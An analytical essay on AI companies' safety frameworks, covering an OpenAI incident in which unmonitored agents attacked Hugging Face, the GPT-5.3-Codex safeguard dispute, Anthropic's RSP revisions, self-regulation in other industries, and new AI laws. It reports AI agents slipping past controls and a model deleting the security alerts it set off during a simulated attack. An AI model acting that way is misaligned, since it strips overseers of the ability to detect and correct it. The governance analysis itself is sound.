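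Fifteen months earlier, in version 2 of the framework, OpenAI had warned that an autonomous model with strong hacking abilities might get past the controls on it, and so weaken the company's ability to manage every other risk. But OpenAI had not attached a rule to this warning that applied in time.

OpenAI later tested the safeguards it was using for customers in July and said on its blog that they would probably have prevented the incident. If so, the company already had safeguards that worked but had not applied them where the incident happened. OpenAI was testing its own safeguards, but the claim is plausible. It reflects somewhat poorly on a policy that made those safeguards a condition of release.

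Since the incident, OpenAI has required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all tests with tools that involve models at least as capable as Sol. The system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and staff who cannot rule out a serious breach within another 30 minutes should stop the work. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring needs about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers. Thresholds are attractive partly because they let a company reserve such demanding safeguards for the models it considers dangerous, but this approach fails when the company underestimates a model.

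### Whether the models were already Critical

Some people thought OpenAI had broken its own rules as well as missed a risk. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, quotes several experts who thought in July that the models appeared to have reached the Critical threshold, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about whether it agreed.

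Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of the threshold covered the incident. But one way to reach the threshold is to exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and he admitted that this phrase left room for argument, because the flaws exploited may not have been of the most serious kind. The other way, a novel attack on a well-defended target, fits the incident better, though OpenAI could reply that Hugging Face was not defended well enough to count.

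The dispute soon mattered less in practice. OpenAI deactivated the prototype, which achieved much of what a halt would have, and 17 days after disclosing the incident it announced that Astra might be Critical. But during those 17 days, outsiders had no way to get a ruling on whether the model had passed the framework's threshold, even though it had apparently done so in public.

METR and Redwood also had little control over the investigation. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting them, but it gave their three researchers only six days with more than a thousand long transcripts and over a million message board entries. The researchers had to use Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, for much of the reading. OpenAI limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July, which left out the first warning signs in May, and did not let them use the prototype.

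The incident shows that the framework gave less protection than a reader would have expected. Someone who read in early July that OpenAI had rated Sol High, and had the safeguards to match, would not have guessed that hundreds of unmonitored agents were about to attack another company. But it doesn't show that the public would have been safer if OpenAI had had no framework, because the company sells security tools and would surely have tested its models' hacking abilities anyway.

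### Promises that companies did not visibly keep

Companies promise both safeguards and reports, and outsiders can more easily tell when a report is missing. They noticed when some companies missed the Seoul deadline and when xAI released Grok 4 without a safety document. A late report matters because customers who have already adopted the model got no help from it in deciding whether to trust the model. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it said it would continue to publish its findings with each "frontier model release". This promise is useful, but OpenAI decides which releases qualify.

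*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checks an older set of promises more systematically. In 2023 the White House persuaded fifteen AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments on matters such as testing, security and public reporting, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The researchers broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. A company got a point on a question if they could find something it had published by the end of 2024 that showed it had done what it promised.

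| | Score |
|---|---|
| Highest company (OpenAI) | 83% |
| Average of all 16 companies | 53% |
| Lowest company (Apple) | 13% |
| Average for protecting model weights from theft | 17% |

Model weights are the trained parameters needed to copy a model. Three of the 30 questions covered the commitment to protect them. On those three, the sixteen companies together earned 8 of a possible 48 points, an average of 17%, and eleven companies earned none.

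A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence, so these figures do not show that companies broke 47% of their promises. The companies had promised public reports on just one of the eight subjects, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences against thieves. Several signatories hardly develop models, so some of the commitments did not suit them. Apple had had only about five months to act.

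The six highest-scoring companies were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and all scored at least 60%. They include the frontier developers whose frameworks matter most. Companies that signed early also tended to score higher than those that signed later. Perhaps the early signers took their promises more seriously, but they may just have already had more safety staff. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, it is hard to tell from public information whether the commitments changed what any company did.

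The study is therefore weak evidence that companies broke their commitments and much better evidence that outsiders cannot tell whether they kept them. The White House set up no way to monitor the sixteen companies that signed, and anyone who assumed they had all done what they promised was doing so without any evidence that could be found in about half the cases. Preparedness frameworks improve on this somewhat, because they are longer and more specific, and companies publish test results under them.

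### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project soon alleged that OpenAI had released it without the safeguards its framework required against a model deceiving people, hiding its abilities or sabotaging safety work. Nolan (2026) gives both sides in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

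OpenAI replied that it had followed its framework, which it said requires these safeguards only if a model combines High cyber ability with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI's tests and its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had found that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. The company conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify the wording in the safety report published with the model.

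The framework's table has a column of required safeguards, which includes protection against misalignment before large-scale internal use, with no condition about autonomy. That condition appears in the neighbouring column, which explains what could go wrong. OpenAI can argue that the safeguard is unnecessary when the danger it addresses is absent. The Midas Project can argue that the safeguard is required regardless, which seems closer to the text.

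The evidence on autonomy was mixed. In its safety report, OpenAI says that GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for its predecessor, and that its performance suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one attack, the model found a way to delete the security alerts it had set off. However, it failed some of the hardest simulations, and it solved none of the multi-stage scenarios in a separate test by Irregular.

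OpenAI also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it was excusing itself from a safeguard because it had not found an ability it did not fully know how to look for. Collman and colleagues had warned against this mistake of treating a test result as the most a model can do. Five months later, after the Hugging Face incident, Johnston pointed out that OpenAI's newer models clearly could work alone for long periods, and asked where the safeguards were.

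The allegation remains unproven. Since January 2026, a California law has required large developers to follow their own frameworks, but the state's attorney general, who enforces it, would not say whether there was an investigation. The case shows how much depends on who interprets a framework. OpenAI wrote the rule, decided what it meant, tested the model and found that the rule did not apply. Even if OpenAI was right, outsiders may have no good reason to believe it. Under the law, someone else could in principle decide whether OpenAI complied.

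### What OpenAI changed in April 2025

Version 2 of OpenAI's framework, from April 2025, contained the competitor clause. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk. Under the new version, Fortune reported, it would consider releasing even a Critical one if a rival had already released something similar. Experts disagreed about the changes, and several praised OpenAI for publishing them voluntarily.

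The clause has strict conditions on paper, including a public announcement, so OpenAI could not easily use it in secret. But the framework's protection still depends partly on the least careful company able to build a similar model. OpenAI did not rely on the clause for Astra, and there is little evidence about how the company would act if a rival released a Critical model without safeguards.

Dropping persuasion fits OpenAI's new conditions for tracked categories, since propaganda usually works slowly and people can respond to it. But a danger may be serious even if it doesn't meet a company's conditions, and OpenAI introduced these conditions in the same document in which it dropped the category.

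A less noticed change in the same revision may have mattered more. The 2023 framework had tracked "model autonomy". Version 2 kept one part of it, self-improvement, as a tracked category, and moved long-range autonomy to a list of research subjects, with no High or Critical threshold of its own. OpenAI explained that it did not yet understand well enough how long-range autonomy would lead to severe harm. That was an honest reason, but a company can easily end up this way with vaguer rules for the dangers it understands less well. Long-range autonomy was later central to both the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute and the Hugging Face incident.

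### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

Anthropic's first RSP said the company would pause training or delay releases whenever its models' capabilities outpaced the safeguards it had promised for them. Each version contained an exception for the behaviour of other developers, and the exceptions grew, though many people understood the commitment as unconditional. Williams and Freund trace the changes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The last row below also draws on Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

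| Version | When Anthropic would pause or delay | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Whenever the required safeguards were not ready | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Whenever the required safeguards were not ready | Another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards |
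| 3.0 (February 2026) | It has a "highly capable" model and a clear lead, or all its rivals with such models can make a strong case that they are safe | No promise to delay in other situations |

Version 3.0 calls a model highly capable if it could produce two years of AI progress, at the average 2018 to 2024 pace, in one year. If Anthropic has such a model and is clearly ahead, it promises to delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is under control, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If its rivals are all being careful, it promises to delay until it is at least as careful as they are.

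This leaves out the situation that seems most likely, in which several companies are close together and only some are careful. It also reverses the default for when Anthropic is unsure. The old policy required the stronger safeguards unless Anthropic could point to a reckless rival, while the new one lets it go ahead without them unless it has good evidence about its lead or its rivals' safety. Anthropic says in the policy that it often won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in, so the default will matter a great deal.

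In the rewrite, Anthropic promised to maintain its existing ASL-3 protections whatever other companies did. But it gave up commitments about more dangerous models. One of these, to have security that could stop spies from most governments, became a recommendation for the whole industry.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic gave three reasons in its announcement. Its thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected, so it often could not tell whether a model had passed one. Governments had moved slowly, and US politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the later safeguards might be impossible for a company to put in place alone. Anthropic said it could have solved this last problem by defining those safeguards to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

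The more basic reason given in the policy is that if a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence the rest. Anthropic wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for, so it removed the promise before the promise had required it to pause.

The first reason is a real discovery, but it is not a strong argument for this change. If a company cannot tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, it can move the threshold or, as Anthropic did with biological weapons in 2025, act before it is sure. Williams and Freund report a better version of the argument, which is that Anthropic had an incentive not to admit it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could bring huge costs or a pause. A policy with milder consequences might produce more honest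 ratings.

The other reasons are less like discoveries. Anthropic had counted from the beginning on governments to help with the later safeguards, and they did not help enough. The original policy was to pause if the safeguards were not ready, but Anthropic rejected a pause because of what its competitors would do.

### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Williams and Freund work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, but write in a personal capacity. They disliked the new policy at first but came to view it more favourably. They already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. If it wasn't going to, it could keep the promise and then use the exception, which would have tempted it to play down the risk, or it could openly drop the promise and offer something else. They prefer the second course and think the new Risk Reports and Roadmap make up for some of the loss.

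Williams and Freund still see drawbacks. A company that releases a dangerous model after promising to pause faces a scandal, but one that admits to a high risk in a Risk Report and then carries on probably does not. They also feared that other companies would copy the weaker promises without the greater openness. The Future of Life Institute found that four leading companies had weakened or dropped promises to pause. This is consistent with the fear, although the other companies had the same commercial pressures as Anthropic and did not need its example. Williams and Freund also point out that if the problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should be pushing harder for a law.

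Mowshowitz is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He agrees that Anthropic was right to announce the change instead of quietly breaking the promise later. But he thinks it broke promises that people had relied on, and that it should lose trust for this even if the new policy is better. He writes that "the experiment" of a company trying to bind itself "is over."

His best evidence is what Anthropic's staff said earlier. When a critic complained in 2023 that the RSP did not make clear when the company would pause, Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic must not have read it. Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Hubinger has since said that he was describing the conditions, not promising that they would never change.

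The two assessments differ mainly because Williams and Freund ask what a company in Anthropic's position could realistically do, while Mowshowitz asks what people believed it had promised. The exception in the footnote matters to Williams and Freund because it shows that the promise was always conditional, but few people were thinking about the footnote. Williams and Freund partly agree with Mowshowitz, since they say Anthropic gave the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct it.

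What people believed matters more for the objection about false assurance. The people in these arguments followed AI safety closely and had read the policy, yet some of them still expected more from it than it delivered. Mowshowitz says that people made major decisions about whether to support Anthropic based on such impressions. That is a harm even compared with having no policy, because without one they would have had nothing to rely on. The size of the harm is harder to judge, since Habryka and others had doubted the promise for years.

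Mowshowitz has said that an extended pause that costs Anthropic a lot would change his mind. The training delay that Anthropic announced in November 2026 is a short step in that direction, and the company presented it as voluntary.

### Whether a living document is a good excuse

Anthropic calls the RSP a "living document", which is generally a good defence of revising it. Nobody in 2023 knew enough to write rules for the models of 2026, so a framework that was never revised would be out of date. But the defence works better for some revisions than for others. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether a change would still make sense if the company had no competitors.

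| Revision | Main reason | Sensible without competitors? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024: allows six months between full rounds of tests, up from three | Constant testing left too little time to improve the tests | Yes |
| Anthropic, October 2024: adds a threshold for models that speed up AI research | Progress might outpace safety testing | Yes |
| Anthropic, March 2025: drops a promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance | Dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels | Probably |
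| OpenAI, April 2025: adds the competitor clause | A rival may release a dangerous model first | No |
| Anthropic, May 2025: stops requiring ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and theft was not the main danger | Yes, but the timing is suspicious |
| Anthropic, February 2026: removes the general promise to pause | Stopping alone might make the world less safe | No |

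The two revisions Anthropic made for technical reasons in 2025 are harder to judge than the table suggests. In March, about two months before it first applied ASL-3, it dropped the promise about the next level's tests. Hubinger had cited a very similar promise in 2023 as evidence that the policy was serious. On 14 May, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which it had to start meeting that same month. Its published arguments for both changes are reasonable. But a company can usually find a reasonable argument for relaxing a rule that is about to become burdensome, and outsiders cannot tell whether it would have found the argument without the deadline.

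Version 3.0 contains both kinds of change. Anthropic replaced a fixed list of future safeguards with a requirement for a strong safety argument because it had learned how hard such lists are to write. It ended its general promise to pause in response to competition. It also removed the lower of two thresholds for automating AI research, just after saying that it was becoming hard to rule out that a model had reached one of them. Accepting the living-document defence for the first change does not require accepting it for the other two.

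A change that fails the test is not necessarily wrong. If a pause by one company would hand the lead to a worse one, a promise to pause regardless could do harm. OpenAI's competitor clause rests on similar reasoning. Competition can even strengthen a framework a little. In version 3.0, Anthropic says it will make a significant effort to catch up if a rival adopts a clearly better safeguard at a cost Anthropic could match, although it does not promise to delay anything in the meantime. But promises that depend on rivals are weakest when the race is closest, which is when the people relying on them have most reason to want them kept.

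## Survey experiments and the record of self-regulation in other industries

Critics who worry that voluntary frameworks will displace laws assume that voters and officials will want a law less once they hear that companies are already doing something. Researchers have tested this assumption by telling people about companies' voluntary steps and measuring their support for regulation. These studies have mostly covered environmental problems, and their results conflict.

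### Experiments on voluntary steps and support for law

The best-known experiments support the critics. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, studied voters, activists and government officials, who often press for environmental rules. The researchers first asked participants how much they supported various strict laws, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink, then described what companies might do voluntarily and asked again.

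The descriptions varied in whether companies made their plastic containers from 70% or 30% recycled material, and in whether all or half of the industry took part. Even fairly modest steps made all three groups less keen on strict laws, and the effect was strongest when every company joined.

In simulations of the political contest reported in Malhotra (2019), supporters of strict regulation came out ahead in 68% of cases when industry took no voluntary action. This fell to 16% when the whole industry took weak steps and 4% when it took strong ones. An industry could therefore get most of the political benefit with weak steps, as long as every company took part.

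These figures make the change in opinion look larger than it was, because a law that 52 out of 100 people support loses its majority if three of them change their minds. The researchers also asked the same people the same question before and after showing them the companies' promises, so some may have guessed that their answers were supposed to change.

Preparedness frameworks look uncomfortably like weak industry-wide measures. Most leading developers have one, but SaferAI's median score for them was 18%. If people respond to frameworks as they did to recycled plastic, widespread adoption could weaken demand for a law more than the quality of the frameworks does.

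But a later attempt to reproduce the result mostly failed. Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023), in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, ran two experiments with more than 2,800 people, chosen to represent the US population. In the first, some people read about Coca-Cola's real pledges to reduce plastic waste, and the researchers asked everyone about bottle-deposit laws. The pledges had no statistically significant effect on support for the laws. They improved people's opinion of Coca-Cola's honesty but did not make the company more persuasive for or against a law.

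In the second experiment, Kim and colleagues tried to make opinions as easy to change as possible. They chose insecticides that harm bees, because few people have firm views on the subject and Malhotra and colleagues had found their largest effect there. They described Walmart's efforts, added praise from an environmental group, and gave everyone some arguments against regulation. Support for regulation still rose slightly instead of falling, by about 3 points on a 100-point scale, which is too little to matter much.

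Two opposite reactions seem to explain the small overall effect. People who read about Walmart's efforts were more likely to think the problem was already being solved, which was associated with less support for a law. They were also more likely to think Walmart would not fight a law, which was associated with more support. Kim and colleagues then repeated the earlier test, in which a whole industry acts. They found no effect across all participants, but support fell by less than 2 points among those who had taken in what they read.

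Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, found that company announcements on matters such as cage-free eggs could increase support for a law, depending on people's politics. Malhotra and colleagues' result may differ because they asked about much stricter laws, while Dana and Nadler asked about laws requiring what the companies were already doing. Voluntary action could easily make the stricter laws seem unnecessary and the others seem practical. Kim and colleagues' results don't fit this explanation perfectly, because one of the laws they asked about was a complete ban on the insecticides.

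If the explanation is right, frameworks would help a law that requires companies to follow their own frameworks and hurt one that requires much more. Christiano's hope that frameworks would make regulation easier could then be correct for the first kind of law, and the critics' fear of displacement correct for the second.

Even a small effect on public opinion could decide a close vote. *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (2021) bases the conclusion in its title on a Swiss referendum about how companies behave in other countries. Stricter rules won 50.7% of the vote in November 2020 and failed only because most cantons voted against them.

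Kim and colleagues ran their experiments only on the general public. For AI, the most important omission is officials, who, like activists, follow policy more closely than the public and have more influence over it. The researchers say their results are little evidence of whether voluntary steps make a company more credible when it lobbies regulators directly. The results also don't show whether activists respond by working on company policies instead of laws. People concerned about AI have spent years advising companies on their frameworks and criticising them, and nobody has measured how much of that effort would otherwise have gone into legislation.

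### What people think about AI companies regulating themselves

Nobody appears to have published an experiment of this kind about AI, in which researchers tell some people but not others about a company's preparedness framework, then compare the two groups' support for a law. Such an experiment would be cheap, and several researchers have come close to running it.

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. The positive messages lowered support for regulation, so reassuring news about AI can reduce demand for a law, at least shortly after people read it. But the messages were about the technology's effects, not companies' safety promises. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), researchers told some participants that an AI company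 had safeguards to reduce its model's suffering and others that it had none. They then asked whether participants supported the company's project, but not whether they wanted a law.

The largest recent experiment on regulating AI comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025, they asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of hypothetical proposals. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first and gave authority to either government or technology companies. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it put safety first, but only about 3 points more likely if it put government in charge.

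The preference for government came from China, Germany, the UK and the US. People in India and South Africa had no clear preference, and Brazilians slightly preferred that companies regulate themselves. Highly educated people with high incomes and professional or managerial jobs preferred government more strongly than others did. Most people therefore seem to care much more about whether the rules protect them than about who writes the rules. A company that convinces people its framework protects them might weaken their support for a law, although Lundgren and Tallberg did not test this.

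Surveys give mixed evidence on whether trust in companies reduces support for regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between the two. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), using US data from 2023, found that trust in AI companies no longer predicted support for stronger regulation once it controlled for how risky people thought AI was. Trust may therefore reduce support mainly by making AI seem less dangerous, which is how false assurance would lead to displacement. But these data are only correlational, and people may instead trust the companies because they already think AI is safe.

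American polls offer little evidence that frameworks have calmed the public. In Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), shortly before Anthropic published the first RSP, 82% of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate AI. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between policies. They preferred required safety reviews to voluntary ones by 65% to 22%, and government-led standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. The institute favours regulation, but it presented most of the options alongside the strongest objection to each, and the margins are large.

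One pair of questions in that poll comes close to testing displacement. When the only alternative to a ban was a local data centre with no AI-specific rules, 57% of voters supported the ban, but support fell to 38% when the alternative was a data centre with required safeguards. Safeguards therefore made the strictest policy less popular, as Malhotra and colleagues would predict. But these safeguards were compulsory, and a company's promise might have impressed voters less.

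Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a poll of 1,690 adults, also from June. 43% thought the rules that AI companies had proposed for their own industry were designed mainly to benefit the companies, 9% thought they were designed mainly to protect the public, and 33% said they did not know enough to judge. 56% said they did not know enough to have an opinion on whether the US government or Anthropic was better at deciding if a model was safe.

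In another 2026 survey, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Demand for a law was still high after more than two years of frameworks. It might have been higher without them, but on some questions it probably could not have been much higher. In the Verasight poll, for example, 89% supported making companies publish their safety test results.

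The simplest explanation is that most people have never heard of preparedness frameworks, so the frameworks have neither reassured them nor reduced their support for a law. If frameworks do reduce support for a law, they probably do so among legislators, their staff and the experts who advise them. Polls of the general public give almost no information about those people's views, and a law can fail despite popular support if few voters care enough to punish a politician who opposes it.

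### The chemical industry's programme

Older industries give better evidence about whether self-regulation makes companies safer. Responsible Care, a programme of the American chemical industry, resembles preparedness frameworks more closely than most self-regulation programmes do. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The industry's US trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, responded with codes of good practice and required all its members to adopt them. Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations have imposed such codes only in industries that the public and government distrust or consider inherently unsafe.

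Each member assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. At first, nobody from outside checked these assessments, and the association had no explicit penalties for members that did badly.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members' pollution with that of other chemical companies. They found no sign that the programme had made members improve faster, and if anything, members had improved more slowly than non-members. They concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions, because some companies will take advantage of the others.

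Companies that join a programme may already differ from those that do not, which might explain a slow improvement among members. The programme looked even worse in a later analysis that allowed for this. Between 1988 and 2001, members' plants released about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than similar plants owned by non-members. Pollution from all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the difference equalled roughly four years of progress.

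Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, explains why this can happen. When one company causes a disaster, the whole industry's reputation suffers, so every company gains if the industry behaves better. But each company gets that benefit whether or not it pays for improvements itself. A careless company also has a particular reason to join a respected programme, because it can benefit from the careful members' good name.

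Responsible Care did more harm than good if members used it as a substitute for cleaning up. The 16% figure does not prove that they did, but it shows that companies can perform poorly under a detailed code, even when the chief executive signs every report. Outsiders know this only because US law made chemical plants publish how much of each toxic substance they released, which let researchers compare members with non-members.

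From 2005 the association required outside certification. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no statistically significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so a real improvement might not show up in the data. The certifiers also checked mainly whether a company had a proper management system, and a plant with good procedures on paper can still be dangerous.

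King is more positive about the reforms. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he cites a federal report as saying that his research with Lenox directly helped the programme "achieve its promise". He may be right, though he is describing the influence of his own work. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017, and that nearly 1,200 of their facilities undergo outside audits. It doesn't compare members with non-members, so the 6% could reflect new laws, better technology or changes in what the plants make. AI companies' accounts of their own frameworks have the same problem.

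### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

Supporters of self-regulation usually prefer the example of nuclear power. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of that year, the companies that ran American nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another.

INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes experienced people from other nuclear companies, who can recognize a badly run plant and are hard to mislead. They watch the staff at work, write a detailed report and rate the plant. INPO does not publish the reports, but chief executives learn how their plants compare with the rest, and the industry's leaders have put pressure on those whose plants rate poorly.

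Safety improved a great deal. A typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and about one by the early 1990s. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government regulator, also tightened its rules after the accident, so INPO was not responsible for all of the improvement. Every operator joined INPO, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members, as they could in the chemical industry.

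Companies had several reasons to take peer review seriously. The regulator could fine a company or close its plant, so ignoring INPO was risky. Each company also had good reason to care how other companies ran their reactors. They insured one another's plants through a shared insurer, which required INPO membership and considered the ratings when setting prices. Federal law requires all reactor operators to contribute if an accident at any plant causes more damage than that plant's own insurance covers, and each could owe more than $100 million per reactor. Another meltdown might also have turned the public against every nuclear plant in the country.

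The Peach Bottom plant, also in Pennsylvania, shows how these pressures worked together. INPO criticised its management for years, but the company did not deal with the problems until the regulator ordered the plant to shut down in 1987, after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent a harsh letter to the board, and the company's top two executives soon left.

Even this system can miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Neither INPO nor the regulator had noticed the damage as it grew.

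### Stockbrokers under a government supervisor

Self-regulation has even more legal power in American finance. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private organisation that writes rules for stockbrokers and examines their firms. The law requires almost any firm that trades securities for the public to be a member. FINRA can fine firms or ban people from the industry, so its rules are much harder to ignore than a company's own framework.

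The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises FINRA. It approves most of FINRA's rules, inspects its work and hears appeals against its punishments. This lets the industry pay for detailed supervision by specialists while the government keeps the final say.

The SEC has needed that power. In the 1990s, many dealers on the Nasdaq stock market avoided certain price steps, which made trading more expensive for their customers. FINRA's predecessor was supposed to police the dealers, but it was too close to them and did little. In 1996 the SEC publicly criticised it and made it reform. Even a private regulator with strong legal powers can protect its members at the public's expense. So AI would need a supervisor willing to act against an industry body.

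FINRA may also have displaced some stricter rules. Malhotra cites its introduction of "circuit breakers", which pause trading when prices move too violently. These may have made the government less likely to tax or ban high-frequency trading. Even if they did, the circuit breakers could still have been good policy, since they deal directly with crashes and a tax might not.

### Which conditions frontier AI meets

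King writes that successful programmes use the threat of government regulation, or pressure from campaign groups, to discipline their members. These programmes also have a clear and impartial way to check compliance, often through outsiders, and a way to change their rules with experience. The three industries broadly fit this description, and nuclear power adds another condition, that companies share the losses when one of them fails.

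| Condition | Chemicals before 2005 | Nuclear power | Stockbrokers | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for breaking the rules | No explicit penalty | Dearer insurance, pressure from peers, closure by the regulator | Fines and bans | Mostly damage to reputation, with some new legal penalties |
| Outside inspection | None | Regular visits to every plant | Regular examinations that firms cannot refuse | At some companies, on terms they agree to |
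| Government that can step in | Could pass stricter laws | Regulator that licenses every plant | Supervisor that approves the rules | A few laws in force and others under debate |
| Shared losses | Reputation | Insurance and reputation | Mainly reputation | Mainly reputation |

In 2023, frontier AI looked much like the early chemical programme. Companies wrote their own rules, assessed themselves and faced no formal penalty. Since then, California's law and the evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI have made it more like the other two industries. But the law has not yet led to a public penalty, and the evaluators cannot make a company act on their findings. Some frontier developers plan to set up an industry body, which could standardise inspections but would still need penalties that its members could not refuse.

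The threat of law is harder to assess. Polls suggest that Americans would support strict rules, and politicians have threatened to impose them. But Anthropic cited slow government action as a reason for weakening its RSP. If King is right that voluntary programmes depend on the threat of law, slow governments should worry the frameworks' supporters as much as their critics.

AI companies share a reputation to some extent, since a catastrophe caused by one would probably lead to strict rules for all. But unlike nuclear operators, they have no shared insurance, and a rival's smaller failures can benefit them. American nuclear companies in the 1980s mostly had local monopolies, so they could share what they knew about safety without losing customers. They could also usually recover the cost of improvements through electricity prices. AI companies compete for the same customers and researchers,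 and some of what an inspector learns could help a rival, as with the evidence Anthropic removed from METR's assessment.

AI also changes much faster than nuclear technology. INPO can visit a plant every two years because the plant will be mostly the same at the next visit, but an AI company may have replaced its best model several times by then. Embedded evaluators are a sensible answer to this if they stay long enough.

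Measurement is a harder problem. Chemical plants release pollution every day, and reactors have small faults that are early signs of larger ones, so inspectors can compare companies long before anyone dies. AI companies have no agreed measure like tonnes of toxic waste. They have smaller incidents, such as unauthorised actions by agents or successful attempts to get round a safeguard, but they mostly decide for themselves which ones to count and disclose. If every frontier developer had to report these incidents in the same way, researchers could compare AI companies roughly as King and Lenox compared chemical companies.

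Frontier AI does have the advantage of involving very few companies, which can watch one another more easily than a large chemical association can watch its members. Each also knows that its behaviour affects the industry's reputation. But some of the strongest competitors are in China, and many of them release open-weight models that anyone can run without the original safeguards. An American industry body could not inspect or fine those companies. INPO never had this problem, because every reactor it oversaw was in a fixed place under a regulator that could shut it down.

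## Whether frameworks have delayed law or supplied its content

In 2023 no government required an AI company to have a preparedness framework. By the end of 2025, California, New York and the European Union had all adopted rules built around such frameworks. Voluntary frameworks therefore did not prevent law altogether. They may still have led to weaker laws, which is much harder to rule out.

### What the three sets of rules require

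The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and review it every year, as Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, send it confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and protect whistleblowers.

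New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, ended up much like SB 53. The EU instead divides its rules between a law and a voluntary code of practice. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and keep the models secure, but gives few details. The code supplies the details, which include writing and following a risk framework. Meta declined to sign the code, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act.

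Many of the details below come from the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* and from *Toward a Federal Framework* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. *Toward a Federal Framework* compares nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
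| Outside evaluation | Optional, but the company must disclose whether it used any | Same as SB 53 | Required by the code, with exceptions |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who enforces it | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |
| When it applies | From January 2026 | From January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

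For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million, while the maximum under California's SB 53 would be $1 million per violation. A company that obeys SB 53 therefore probably does so more for its reputation than to avoid the fine.

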